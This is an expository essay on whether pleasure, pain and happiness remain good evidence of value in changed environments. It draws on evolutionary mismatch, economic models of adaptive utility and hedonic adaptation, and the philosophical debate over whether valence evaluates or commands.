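# Whether Pleasure, Pain and Happiness Still Track Value When the Environment Changes

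## Affective signals, value and the argument from environmental change

Pleasures, pains, emotions and moods guide behaviour, and they may also be affective signals, meaning that they carry information about how things are going. According to evolutionary accounts, natural selection favoured feelings that drew our ancestors towards food, mates and safety, and away from injury, because these feelings helped them leave descendants. Most people now live in very different environments. Whether their feelings are still good evidence of what is valuable depends on what feelings respond to, which is a scientific question, and on what value is, which is a philosophical one.

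The taste for sweet things is a simple example. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) attributes its near-universal appeal to the fact that sweetness has long indicated calories and safety, since sweet foods are rarely poisonous. Apart from honey, highly concentrated sweets entered the human diet only recently. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, about 150 of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, give some idea of how much sugar people get without shops. *Oral health in transition* (Crittenden, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2017) reports that honey and bee larvae provide roughly 11 to 15% of calories in their bush camps. When sugar is that hard to get, it makes sense to eat it whenever it is available.

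Britain's sugar supply changed within a couple of years. Wartime rationing limited each person to about 8 ounces of sugar a week and 12 ounces of sweets a month. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, give the average adult's intake as 41 grams a day in early 1953 and around 80 grams by the third quarter of 1954. Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) describe this as a near doubling immediately after rationing ended. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, finds a more gradual rise, because the government loosened the rules in steps and household intake had already reached about 63 grams a day before full abolition in September 1953. On either account, people's taste for sugar presumably stayed much the same while consumption followed the supply.

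The harm is harder to establish than the rise in intake. Zheng and colleagues compared about 63,000 people born around the end of rationing, and those exposed to it in the womb and for their first year or two had a 20% lower rate of cardiovascular disease as adults than those never exposed. Cirillo, writing about a cancer study that used the same natural experiment, notes that people also began eating more fat, more fruit and vegetables and more calories in total, so the results cannot isolate the effect of sugar. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that only 19% of adults and 9% of children in the UK stay within the recommended limit for free sugars. The pleasure of sweetness, which once went with scarce energy, now very often goes with a surplus.

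### Feelings, moods, judgements and reports

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of an experience, such as the pleasantness of a sweet taste. Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that bodily pains and pleasures, emotions, moods and felt desires all have it. In pain, valence is separable from the rest of the experience, since one component registers where on the body the damage is and another makes the experience unpleasant.

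Not all emotion researchers use "valence" in this way. *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (Walle and Dukes, 2023) reports a survey in which 175 respondents, recruited mostly through the journals and mailing lists of emotion research, chose among five definitions. "A subjective feeling of good or bad" received 79% of the choices. But when respondents rated each definition out of 100, they also gave about 40, on average, to the idea that valence is a fit or clash with one's goals, and about 40 to the idea that it is a tendency to approach or avoid something. They also disagreed about whether pleasant and unpleasant are two ends of one scale or two separate scales, which would allow an experience to be both at once. The majority's definition is the most useful for asking whether feelings track value, because it leaves open what the feeling goes along with.

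When someone enjoys a slice of cake, the enjoyment is a momentary feeling. The same person may have been low for weeks, which is a mood. A mood seems to concern more than a single event, and Carruthers mentions the view that moods reflect a general appraisal of the opportunities the current environment offers. If this person considers their life as a whole, they may still conclude that it is going well because they have steady work and good friends. That conclusion is a judgement of satisfaction with life. If an interviewer phones and they answer "eight out of ten", that answer is a report, which depends on the judgement, how the interviewer words the question and what the person is willing to tell a stranger.

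Official statistics measure some of these separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, distinguishes three things in its guidelines (OECD, 2025): affect (feelings and emotional states), life evaluation (a considered assessment of one's life) and eudaimonia (a sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile). For affect, it favours questions about a short period such as the past day, since these give the most accurate answers. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD counts the answers as one component of well-being, alongside others such as health, income, safety and social connections.

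The distinctions matter because evidence about one of these states may have little bearing on another. Even if sweetness is now a poor guide to diet, people could still be right about how satisfied they are with their lives. A flaw in a survey question about life satisfaction would also not show whether sweetness is a good guide to diet.

### What a feeling might track

A signal tracks something if it reliably rises and falls as that thing does. A pleasant feeling might track at least three things, which may not rise and fall together.

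Value can mean three things here. The first is fitness, an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. The second is well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains as how well a person's life is going for that person. A tenth child may raise a parent's fitness but lower the parent's well-being by leaving them exhausted and poor. The third is what is good overall, which includes what is good for other people and perhaps things that are good for nobody in particular. The entry's example is the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Giving money to charity may likewise be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question. Feelings can easily differ from the overall good. Walle and Dukes mention schadenfreude, pleasure at another's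 misfortune, which may be morally wrong.

Some philosophers, called welfarists, hold that well-being is the only value, and therefore that what is good overall depends entirely on how well individual lives go. Even on this view, one person's pleasure is not the same as everyone's good. Welfarism also leaves open what well-being is, a question with three standard families of answers.

*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, how much an experience adds to well-being depends on its intensity and duration.

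*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Many versions give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or to the desires one would have if fully informed, to avoid counting every passing urge.

*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not just because people enjoy or want them. The list can also include pleasure.

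Robert Nozick's experience machine shows where these views disagree. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their ever knowing that the experiences were artificial. Hedonism implies that a life on the machine could be as good for someone as a real one that felt the same. A desire theorist can reply that the person wanted to write a novel and has not written one. On most objective lists, the person would also lack something, such as real friends or knowledge of their actual situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the example as a quick refutation of hedonism, since hedonists can question how much weight our intuitions about it deserve. But the example shows why the choice of theory matters to whether feelings track well-being. For a hedonist, the pleasure on the machine is well-being, while on the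 other two views a person can have that pleasure and still lack much of what makes a life go well.

### The argument

The case for distrusting feelings in new environments runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped affective signals to go with what served fitness in ancestral environments.
2. That link can weaken when the environment changes.
3. Human environments have changed in the relevant ways.
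4. A feeling is evidence of value only where some reliable link holds between the feeling and value.

Therefore, in new environments, feelings are poor evidence of value.

The claim about selection comes from evolutionary psychology and psychiatry. Nesse and Ellsworth (2009), in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, hold that emotions are pleasant or unpleasant because selection shapes special processes for situations that affected fitness in the past. According to Carruthers, selection made some things rewarding, such as eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty, orgasm, and signs that other members of one's community like or admire one. It also made bodily damage, nausea, immediate danger and other people's contempt unpleasant. Other things acquire their value through learning. For example, someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks.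 The philosopher Veit, whom *Consciousness at sea* quotes, describes valence as a common currency that reflects the fitness values of the actions an animal could take. Formal models of selection suggest why valence would work through stand-ins for fitness like those Carruthers lists.

The link between feelings and value can weaken because feelings respond to cues. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe evolved mechanisms as "if–then" rules, such as if there is sweet food, then eat it immediately. This rule applies whether or not the eater needs the calories. Yong and colleagues distinguish the ways in which such rules go wrong. A cue may arrive at the wrong strength, as when frogs in urban wetlands hear thinner choruses than they would at a natural pond and breed less. Something else may replace the cue, as when moths steer by street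 lamps instead of the moon. Or the mechanism may work normally but lead to harmful behaviour, as when migrating birds keep to their usual ways of flying and hit glass buildings. They also caution that an unpleasant feeling is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong, since anxiety under threat and pain after a loss can be the normal working of the system.

*The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* claims that many inputs to human psychological mechanisms now differ in quantity and intensity, or have lost the associations with fitness that they once had. Yong and colleagues date the large changes to the rise of agriculture about 12,000 years ago, industry about 250 years ago, and information technology about 50 years ago. The phrase "in the relevant ways" is important to this premise because most of the thousands of differences between an office and a foragers' camp have no effect on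 a given feeling. A change is relevant to a feeling if it alters what triggers the feeling, or what happens to people who act on it.

The premise about evidence applies to any signal, including a fuel gauge, whether or not the signal evolved. Sweetness is decent evidence that something in a forest is safe to eat, but not that something in a garage is, because antifreeze is sweet and poisonous. Reed and McDaniel report that it accounts for a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. However, the premise requires only *some* reliable link, which need not be the ancestral one. If experience has taught a person which dishes make them ill, their disgust may be good evidence about those dishes even though no ancestor ever ate them. So the argument also depends on the assumption that learning has not made the signals reliable again after the environment changed.

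### Two assumptions

As it stands, the argument treats a feeling as a sign of value, which makes sense only if the value lies outside the feeling. Many philosophers would deny that it does. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* sets out a view on which pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, because of how they feel. On that view a toothache is bad whether or not it indicates anything about the tooth, and a hedonist about well-being can reply to the argument in the same way. But even if the pleasure of a third slice of cake is good in itself, it may be a bad guide to how much pleasure and pain the rest of the day will contain, let alone the rest of a life. A hedonist can therefore accept a more modest assumption, that much of the value at stake lies outside the feeling one is having *now*. That is enough to raise the question of whether momentary feelings track value, but not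 whether a lifetime's balance of pleasure over pain does, since for the hedonist that balance is well-being.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that what served fitness was a fair guide to value in the first place. Its premises about selection and the environment concern fitness, but its conclusion concerns value. Nesse (1998), in *Emotional disorders in evolutionary perspective*, gives a reason to doubt the assumption, which is that selection designed emotions to maximise "reproductive success, not happiness". Nesse (2005), in *Natural Selection and the Elusiveness of Happiness*, adds that happiness and unhappiness "are not ends; they are means". In a small illustration from the Hadza, Crittenden and colleagues examined the teeth of 75 adults and found that men living in the bush had more decay than men living in villages, probably because they ate so much honey (tobacco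 and marijuana may have contributed). Honey was a valuable source of energy but bad for their teeth, even in surroundings much closer to ancestral ones than those of a modern British town.

If fitness and well-being already diverged widely in ancestral environments, then feelings were poor evidence of well-being before the environment changed. A change might even make them better evidence. Sex with reliable contraception has lost most of its connection with fitness, but few people would say this makes the pleasure in it worse evidence of a good life.

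## Why natural selection steers behaviour by proxies

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Principles of Psychology* that pleasures go with beneficial acts and pains with harmful ones. Animals that enjoyed what injured them would have died out, so the survivors' feelings must be roughly right. Spencer thought this match breaks down when a species' environment changes, as he believed it had for modern humans. His argument explains why feelings might be reliable, but not why animals have feelings about food, warmth or status at all. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, so an animal that wanted only descendants, and worked out the best way to have them, would seem to need no other desires.

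Animals rely on proxies, which are felt or measurable stand-ins for something else that matters. The psychologist Donald Campbell called the internal ones "vicarious selectors" because they act in place of natural selection, stopping harmful behaviour before it kills the animal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry before the poison can harm it. Selectors that evolved later tend to prevent harm further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush.

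Many such selectors overlap, and Heylighen thinks this makes them more trustworthy than artificial measures such as exam scores, which people learn to game. If one selector fails to rule out a sweet but poisonous fruit, another may do so, and natural selection removes animals that make the same mistake systematically. This is plausible for mistakes that recur over many generations, but these safeguards offer little protection against new ones. Selectors that evolved together can also fail together, as when taste, smell and hunger all lead a person to eat a doughnut.

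### What selection "knows" and what the individual knows

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, attribute the need for proxies to a lack of information. They show that a creature with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. But such an understanding is very hard to build into a brain. Random mutations can easily strengthen a sexual urge, but they are much less likely to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure varies with age and health. Likewise, if carrots improve health, animals that like carrots slightly more will leave more descendants, even if they don't know why carrots are healthy. When economists write that evolution "knows" that carrots are good, they mean only that selection has favoured animals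 that like them.

Individuals could not learn the same lesson by counting their own offspring, because they have too few. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a choice between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An animal that tries each option once, keeps whichever did better and picks at random after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. Animals that learn this way will therefore average 14/9 offspring after the trials, while animals born with a liking for A will average 5/3. The difference is only about 7%, but over fifty generations it would increase the ratio of animals born with the liking to animals that learn about thirtyfold.

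Selection shapes likings rather than fixing the whole of behaviour because individuals know things that no inherited rule could contain, such as where the fruit is this week. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe this as a division of labour. Inherited tastes reflect a long past in which food was good for survival, and the individual uses local knowledge to find the food.

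Samuelson and Swinkels model how strong such a taste should be. An animal can accept an opportunity, such as a meal, or refuse it. If it accepts, it succeeds (say, by surviving to reproduce) with probability *p*, and if it refuses, with probability *q*. It estimates both probabilities from imperfect signs, using a fixed rule. It values success at 1 and gets an extra pleasure, *y*, from the act of accepting. It accepts if its estimate of *p* − *q*, plus *y*, is above zero.

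Write Δ for the true difference *p* − *q* and δ for the animal's estimate of it. The pleasure that maximises fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

This means the animal should be undecided exactly when accepting and refusing are equally good on average. If it already judged borderline cases correctly, the best *y* would be zero, and it would eat because it understood what eating was for, without any enjoyment.

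In one of their examples, the animal sees *p* perfectly, and *p* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is pure noise, also between 0 and 1. When the two options look equal, *p* averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. An animal that followed only its estimates would therefore turn down too many meals. No other fixed pleasure in eating would correct this error better than one worth 1/3.

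The strength of a pleasure therefore depends on the mistakes that the animal would make without it in borderline cases, and is not a direct measure of how beneficial the act is. Courtship need not be pleasant if an animal likes sex and knows what leads to it. Fears can come apart from dangers in the same way. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite and otherwise seems harmless, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it survive and learn to avoid it. People who cross the swamp get no warning before the bite that kills them. Selection should therefore produce more fear of snakes than of mushrooms, as it apparently has. (The low cost of false alarms is another reason to expect fears that look excessive.)

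Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that pleasures make up for errors of prediction, but deny that pleasure and fitness are therefore unrelated, a conclusion they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels. In their simulations, the correlation between agents' liking for an act and their number of offspring could be positive, negative or nil, depending on whether the agents underestimated or overestimated what the act would do for them. The correlations were tiny, about 0.012 in either direction. But when likings evolved before the ability to predict, a positive association always appeared and then persisted. Korb and Brumley think this was the real order of events, but admit this is speculation. Samuelson and Swinkels actually accept an association too, since they predict that acts with a large expected benefit will tend to be very attractive. So Spencer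 may have been right about the general direction of feelings, even if their intensity is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

The intensity of a feeling can also depend on what is in view. In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, a forager can judge fairly well whether this season's hunting is worth the risk, but not whether a famine is coming, since many good years do not rule one out. The forager therefore does better if its own beliefs decide whether to go hunting but are overridden when meat is already within reach. One way to override them is to make people feel worse when they leave visible food uneaten. In one numerical example, the best push towards accepting an option is three times as strong when the option is in view as when it is not. This would explain why people put cashews away before dinner and may feel better for it, even if they would have resisted eating them. Samuelson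 and Swinkels stress that such conflicts would have been useful to our ancestors and are not simply the product of a changed environment.

They advise asking how much weight a feeling deserves. They would take unease about a business deal and a pregnant woman's food cravings seriously, because choosing whom to trust and eating well during pregnancy mattered throughout human evolution. They would resist the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, because famine is now much less likely. They see no need to conclude that sex is good for you because it is fun, since you may not share the goal that the pleasure evolved to serve.

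### Happiness on a limited scale

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker 2005, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007) adds two limits to the account so far. The body can produce only so much happiness or misery, and people do not notice very small differences in the happiness they expect from their options. Either limit alone would be harmless. People who noticed every difference could rank any number of options within a narrow range of happiness. If the range were unlimited, selection could stretch it until every difference was noticeable.

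Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10 and that differences below 1 go unnoticed. A forager can visit one of two groves, worth 50 and 52. If the happiness scale has to cover all values from 0 to 100, the groves differ by only 0.2 points of happiness, and the forager can't tell which is better. If the scale covers only values from 45 to 55, they differ by 2 points, and the forager picks the better one.

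| Value of the grove | Happiness if the scale spans 0 to 100 | If it spans 45 to 55 | If it spans 75 to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 82 | 8.2 | 10 | 7 |

However, the narrow scale cannot separate options outside its range. In a season when the groves are worth 80 and 82, both score 10 and the forager must again choose at random. The scale works only if its range shifts to cover the available options. Robson and Robalino compare it to a voltmeter, which gives no useful reading if the user sets the range too high or too low.

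Rayo and Becker also derive the best shape for the scale. In their model, a forager's harvest, *y*, is the sum of luck and an average that depends on the forager's choice. The harvest determines happiness, *V*(*y*), which lies between 0 and 1. The forager looks for the choice with the highest expected happiness, but cannot tell it apart from choices whose expected happiness is within a small amount, ε, of the highest, so it picks at random from this set. Selection favours the function *V* that makes the set as small as possible.

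Consider the best choice and the worst choice that the forager still confuses with it. Each gives a probability distribution over harvests, which we can write as *f*(*y* | best) and *f*(*y* | worst). The difference in expected happiness between them is

∫ *V*(*y*) [*f*(*y* | best) − *f*(*y* | worst)] d*y*.

This difference is largest when *V* is 1 for every harvest that is more likely after the best choice and 0 for every harvest that is more likely after the worst. Since the two distributions cross only once, happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at a single benchmark, which lies between the two average harvests. As ε shrinks, the benchmark approaches the average harvest from the best choice. A forager is then happy if its harvest is at least as large as the best choice would yield on average, and unhappy otherwise.

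If luck in the two-grove example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and the jump is at 51, the better grove gives an expected happiness of about 5.8 out of 10 and the worse one about 4.2. This difference of 1.6 is noticeable. It is eight times the difference on the 0 to 100 scale. It is also larger than the difference on the 45 to 55 scale, which is only about 1.3 because luck makes some harvests fall outside that range.

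### Why the benchmark moves

The best benchmark is based on everything that helps predict how well a good chooser would do. If conditions drift from season to season, the last harvest is the best predictor of the next, so happiness depends on beating the last harvest. This produces hedonic adaptation, in which changes in happiness fade after circumstances improve or worsen. A forager who moves to a richer valley is delighted by the first harvest, but then needs an even better one to feel the same delight. In the model, expected happiness is the same in every period, however good or bad the past has been. Everyone ends up choosing well, so only luck makes one period happier than another.

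Neighbours' harvests are also informative because neighbours share the same weather. A harvest of 40 suggests a good decision if everyone else got 30 in a drought, but a bad one if everyone else got 60. So the benchmark rises with what others achieve. When Rayo and Becker combine this with habits, they get the less familiar result that people also get used to their neighbours' success. A neighbour's wealth therefore hurts more when it is new than when the neighbour has always been richer.

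Robson and Robalino describe a simple way a brain might move the scale. The brain sorts outcomes into bins and can compare two outcomes only if they fall into different bins. It makes the fewest errors when the boundaries between bins are closest together where outcomes are most common. With nine boundaries, each of the ten bins should contain a tenth of all outcomes, and the brain then picks the worse of two options 5% of the time. It can approach this spacing by moving the boundaries on either side of a bin slightly closer together whenever an outcome lands in that bin. Robson and Robalino simulated this for 100,000 periods. After the first 20,000, they permanently raised the average outcome from 0.5 to about 0.83, where outcomes could range from 0 to 1. Average utility rose sharply and then sank back to its original level.

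In their model, if outcomes improve steadily, the boundaries lag behind, so average utility stays above its usual level for as long as the improvement continues. Someone whose income rises every year could therefore be happier than someone with a higher but constant income.

Adaptation creates a problem for decisions with lasting effects, because people who knew they would get used to anything would have little reason to improve their circumstances. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, study someone who makes two decisions in a row, such as whether to move to California and then how to live there. After the outcome of the first decision, the person's scale of happiness shifts to make the second as accurate as possible. In one version of the model, this shift leaves the person with the same expected happiness whatever they chose at first. Someone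 who foresaw this would have no reason to make the first choice well, so people who do not foresee it leave more descendants.

The mistaken belief that California will make one much happier may therefore help the system work. In this case, "decision utility", the happiness that guides a choice, differs from "experienced utility", the happiness that follows. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman have suggested that people would choose better if they paid more attention to experienced utility. Robson and Samuelson reply that this could only reduce fitness. They accept that people have no duty to maximise fitness, but see little reason to treat experienced utility as the true measure of welfare.

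### What such a signal measures

If happiness works this way, it ranks a person's current options and does not measure how well their life is going. In the table above, a forager with a grove worth 50 scores 5 when the scale spans 45 to 55, and one with a grove worth 80 also scores 5 when it spans 75 to 85. Someone who knew only the scores could not tell which forager was better fed. The second forager, comparing this year's feelings with those of ten years ago, could not tell whether life had improved.

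The scale moves because moving it helped ancestral foragers to choose, so the level of happiness would have been a poor measure of their circumstances too, even before modern changes to the environment. Such changes can make the signal worse at ranking options, but if the level of happiness never measured life as a whole, they can't be the reason it fails to do so now. How closely the level tracks circumstances depends on how completely the scale resets, which can be partly settled by surveys. If the scale resets slowly or only in part, the level still carries some information about circumstances, especially about recent changes.

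*Biological welfare economics* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) uses the evolutionary origin of emotions to criticise welfare economics, which judges how well a society is doing by people's own evaluations of their happiness. But a hedonist can accept the models of adaptation and conclude that two foragers who are equally happy over their lifetimes are equally well off, and that the larger harvest was never worth much to the one who got it. The models show that happiness can be a poor guide to circumstances, but they don't settle whether circumstances matter apart from the happiness they bring.

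### Objections

These models treat nature as a "principal", the economists' term for someone who designs incentives for someone else, as an owner does for a manager. Robson and Samuelson use this metaphor as a shortcut for a process in which people inherit their utility functions, mutation supplies enough variety, and the type with the highest expected fitness takes over. The shortcut requires that a type's fitness does not depend on how common the other types are. This is doubtful for some desires, such as the desire for status. Not everyone can be at the top, so how much that desire raises a person's fitness depends on how many rivals share it.

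Korb and Brumley object that economists in this field count only an individual's own offspring and so cannot explain why people make sacrifices for relatives. The objection applies less to Rayo and Becker, whose "harvest" stands for all the goals that once promoted reproduction, including the well-being of friends and kin.

The two limits on happiness are also assumptions. If selection could easily widen the range or sharpen perception, there would be less need to move the scale. Rayo and Becker answer that either change would probably take energy. Robson and Samuelson offer some evidence for an upper limit. When researchers electrically stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, the neurons' response rises at first and then levels off. The sudden jump from misery to bliss is less realistic, but the argument holds without it. When Rayo and Becker replace the fixed limits with a penalty that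 grows as feelings become more extreme, they get smoother curves around the same kind of benchmark.

A more serious worry is that the theory may fit the facts because Rayo and Becker had them in mind when they designed it. An earlier version of their paper, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, offers "a unified account of several stylized facts". Stylised facts are simplified generalisations from data, in this case that people get used to things and compare themselves with others. Psychologists and economists had reported both long before, so it is not surprising that the model produces them. A better test would be a prediction nobody had in mind, such as that people mind a neighbour's wealth less the longer the neighbour has had it. Even if that prediction proved correct, it would support the idea of a moving benchmark more than it would support any particular account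 of how the benchmark evolved.

A moving benchmark has several other possible explanations. Rayo and Becker mention Frederick and Loewenstein's view that adaptation protects people from extreme emotional states, which may be bad for their health. On that view, any gain in the accuracy of choices is a side effect. Comparison with others may have evolved because it prompts people to copy neighbours who know better how much to consume.

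Another possibility is that happiness helps people learn by registering surprise. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016) cites an experiment by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's momentary happiness during an economic game depended on their current earnings, their recent expectations, and the difference between what they expected and what they got. A brain that learned from its prediction errors would produce this pattern whether or not its range of feeling was limited. On most of these accounts, a person's level of happiness is weak evidence of their long-term circumstances. Only Rayo and Becker's account gives a reason to expect the scale to settle where it best separates the available options.

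The models may also not describe felt happiness. Robson and Robalino are confident that activity in the brain represents utility and drives choice, but less sure that people feel it as pleasure. Their main evidence comes from two monkeys whose dopamine neurons responded to unexpected amounts of juice in close proportion to the value inferred from the monkeys' choices. The experiment did not measure how much the monkeys enjoyed the juice. If the signal that guides choice is separate from enjoyment, a theory of how that signal adapts may not apply to enjoyment.

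## What pleasure and pain represent, and when they are in error

To claim that a pleasure or pain is in error, one has to know what its function is to indicate, if anything. A thermometer that reads 20°C inside a freezer is wrong because its function is to indicate temperature. The length of its shadow varies with the height of the sun, but the shadow can't be wrong, because it doesn't have the function of indicating that height. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain have such a function. Evaluativists hold that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent things as good or bad, so a feeling can be false. Imperativists hold that these feelings are more like commands, which cannot be false.

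### Harm and fitness

Many evaluativists start from a tracking theory of representation. On this theory, a mental state represents a property if it varies with that property "under optimal conditions", roughly when the system is working as it should and nothing unusual in the surroundings interferes. An experience of green varies with green things in good light, so it represents green, and having it when nothing green is there is an illusion. The sensory part of pain fits this theory because it varies with where the damage is. The unpleasantness, which is separable from the sensation, is harder to fit. *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)* (Kozuch, 2018) mentions patients with excruciating chronic pain who, after surgeons removed their anterior cingulate cortex, report that they still feel the pain but do not mind it.

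Sore throats, pulled muscles and cuts are all unpleasant, but it is not obvious what else they have in common. Kozuch calls this the Covariation Problem. Solving it requires finding a property that does not depend on anyone's experience of it, that has a place in science, and that varies with pleasantness and unpleasantness under optimal conditions.

Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed in 2011 that an unpleasant pain represents a bodily disturbance as apt to harm. In *Tye's new take on pain*, Martínez quotes their formula, which says that a pain represents a certain type of bodily disturbance as being in a certain place and as being bad for the person to a certain degree. Representing the disturbance and its location accounts for the sensation, and representing it as bad accounts for the unpleasantness. They define harm, roughly, as whatever hinders a system or one of its parts from performing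 its function. On their account, pleasure represents a bodily event as apt to benefit.

Kozuch objects that some of the strongest feelings come with little or no bodily harm or benefit. Being left out of a group hurts without causing any injury, a parent who sees a child badly hurt is physically unharmed, and orgasm does little for health. Cutter and Tye could reply that exclusion causes stress, which damages health. Kozuch answers that this would explain why the feeling is unpleasant but not why it is so intense, since a single insult can feel terrible and do almost no lasting damage.

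Kozuch's own proposal is that a feeling represents the average effect that events of a certain type have on a person's fitness, counting the copies of their genes that relatives carry. People seek more of what felt good and avoid what felt bad, roughly in proportion to the intensity of the feeling. As Spencer argued, animals that enjoyed injuries would have died out. But an animal that found scratches unbearable would also be at a disadvantage, because it would not crawl through a thicket to reach a meal it badly needed. Selection should therefore push feelings towards matching the average effects of the events that cause them. The average matters because most single events make no difference to fitness. Sex often does not lead to conception, but the occasions when it does raise the average enormously.

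This argument works better for whether a feeling is pleasant than for how intense it is. Kozuch claims only that selection pushes feelings towards matching fitness, and accepts that the match may be loose. But if Samuelson and Swinkels are right that the best strength for a pleasure depends on the mistakes it corrects, selection may push intensity towards a level that doesn't match fitness.

Carruthers also thinks that valence represents adaptive value, but bases the argument on valence's role in learning and decisions. When someone is about to eat an apple, the brain retrieves a stored value for apples and forms an expectation of how pleasant this one will be. It then raises the stored value if the apple is better than expected and lowers it if the apple is worse. In later decisions, the brain combines the value of each option with the chance of getting it and the effort required. Carruthers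 argues that valence came to have this role because it carries information about what is good or bad for survival and reproduction, and that this makes it a representation of adaptive value. The eater doesn't need a concept of fitness for valence to represent it, just as many animals can sense roughly how many things are in front of them without a concept of number.

### Must optimal conditions be ancestral?

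Kozuch's theory allows feelings to be false. In a migraine, the brain probably mistakes an abnormal event in the body for something like a head injury. Vaccinations hurt although they protect people, and they are too recent for selection to have made them pleasant, if it ever would. Kozuch gives a similar explanation of overeating, drug addiction and some people's preference for video games over company. These probably lower fitness, but they have not been around long enough for selection to make them less enjoyable.

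Such cases do not refute the theory, because it requires feelings to vary with fitness only under optimal conditions. The definition of "optimal" matters, because a theory that could blame every failure on the conditions would be impossible to refute. For Cutter and Tye, optimal conditions are the sort for which a system was designed by "natural selection or by analogous processes" during an individual's development. Natural selection points to the ancestral environment, but the developmental processes seem to include learning, so a modern kitchen could count as optimal for a disgust that someone acquired there. Kozuch asks only that the environment be relatively stable and that the system not malfunction. A city could meet the stability requirement if it stayed the same for long enough. Optimal conditions therefore need not be ancestral, although for unlearned human feelings no later environment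 has lasted long enough to replace the ancestral one.

These conditions determine only what a feeling represents, and whether it is accurate depends on the facts at the time. If a thermometer is calibrated in a laboratory and then hung in a kitchen, its reading is right or wrong about the kitchen. Likewise, if the pleasure of eating represents a benefit to fitness, it is inaccurate whenever eating more lowers fitness, even if it was useful to our ancestors. Kozuch seems to agree, since the paper describes average fitness effects as changing when the environment changes. One could hold instead that the pleasure represents the effect that eating used to have, but then it would always be accurate and would be no guide to the present.

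### Feelings as commands

Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue that valence is like a command. A command such as "Close the door!" can be satisfied, but unlike the statement "The door is closed", it can't be true or false. On their view, a pleasant experience has the content "More of this experience!" and an unpleasant one "Less of this experience!" Martínez, who applied the idea to the painfulness of pain in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, thinks the command is about the world. For Martínez, the pleasure of chocolate has the content "Get more chocolate!", and the pain of a scalded hand directs its owner to get rid of the disturbance in the hand. Calling these states commands means only that their function is to direct behaviour rather than to carry information.

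One argument for this view is that people act on unpleasant feelings they know to be misleading. Someone who has bitten into a hot pepper rushes to drink milk while knowing that their mouth is undamaged. Barlassina argues in *Valence* that if the unpleasantness were an evaluation of damage in the mouth, knowing the evaluation to be false should stop the person from acting on it. An evaluativist can reply that perceptions often persist when we know they are wrong, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. This explains why the mouth still burns, but not so well why the person runs for the milk, since people who know the stick is straight do not treat it as bent. Barlassina and Khan Hayward add that people in pain want to be rid of the pain as well as the damage. A mere message about damage would not explain this, and other critics object that such a message would not be bad in itself.

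Moods are also difficult for evaluativists. *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina 2020) describes a man who wakes up miserable although nothing in his life seems bad to him. If his misery is not about anything, it cannot be in error. Carruthers replies that moods do concern the world. To a depressed person, a blue sky or a favourite piece of music seems flat, and it seems bad that nothing seems good.

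Carruthers also objects to imperativism. People stare at gruesome accidents even though the sight is unpleasant. If the unpleasantness were a command to have less of the experience, they should look away. On Carruthers's evaluativist view, it makes sense to attend to bad things because they are important to know about. The brain evidence also seems to favour evaluativism. Valence signals occur in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, which neuroscientists think encodes the value of outcomes, rather than in the areas that plan movements and keep goals in mind.

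Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, reply that "get less of this" is neither a plan of movement nor a goal. A marathon runner's discomfort can push her towards stopping while she still fully intends to finish. They also think the command view fits the facts about learning equally well. Someone who expects to love a carambola and finds it dull will be less keen on the next one. Carruthers would call this a lower stored value, while Martínez and Barlassina would call it a weaker command. The "values" that models of decision-making assign to options may only measure what a person prefers, without representing anything as good.

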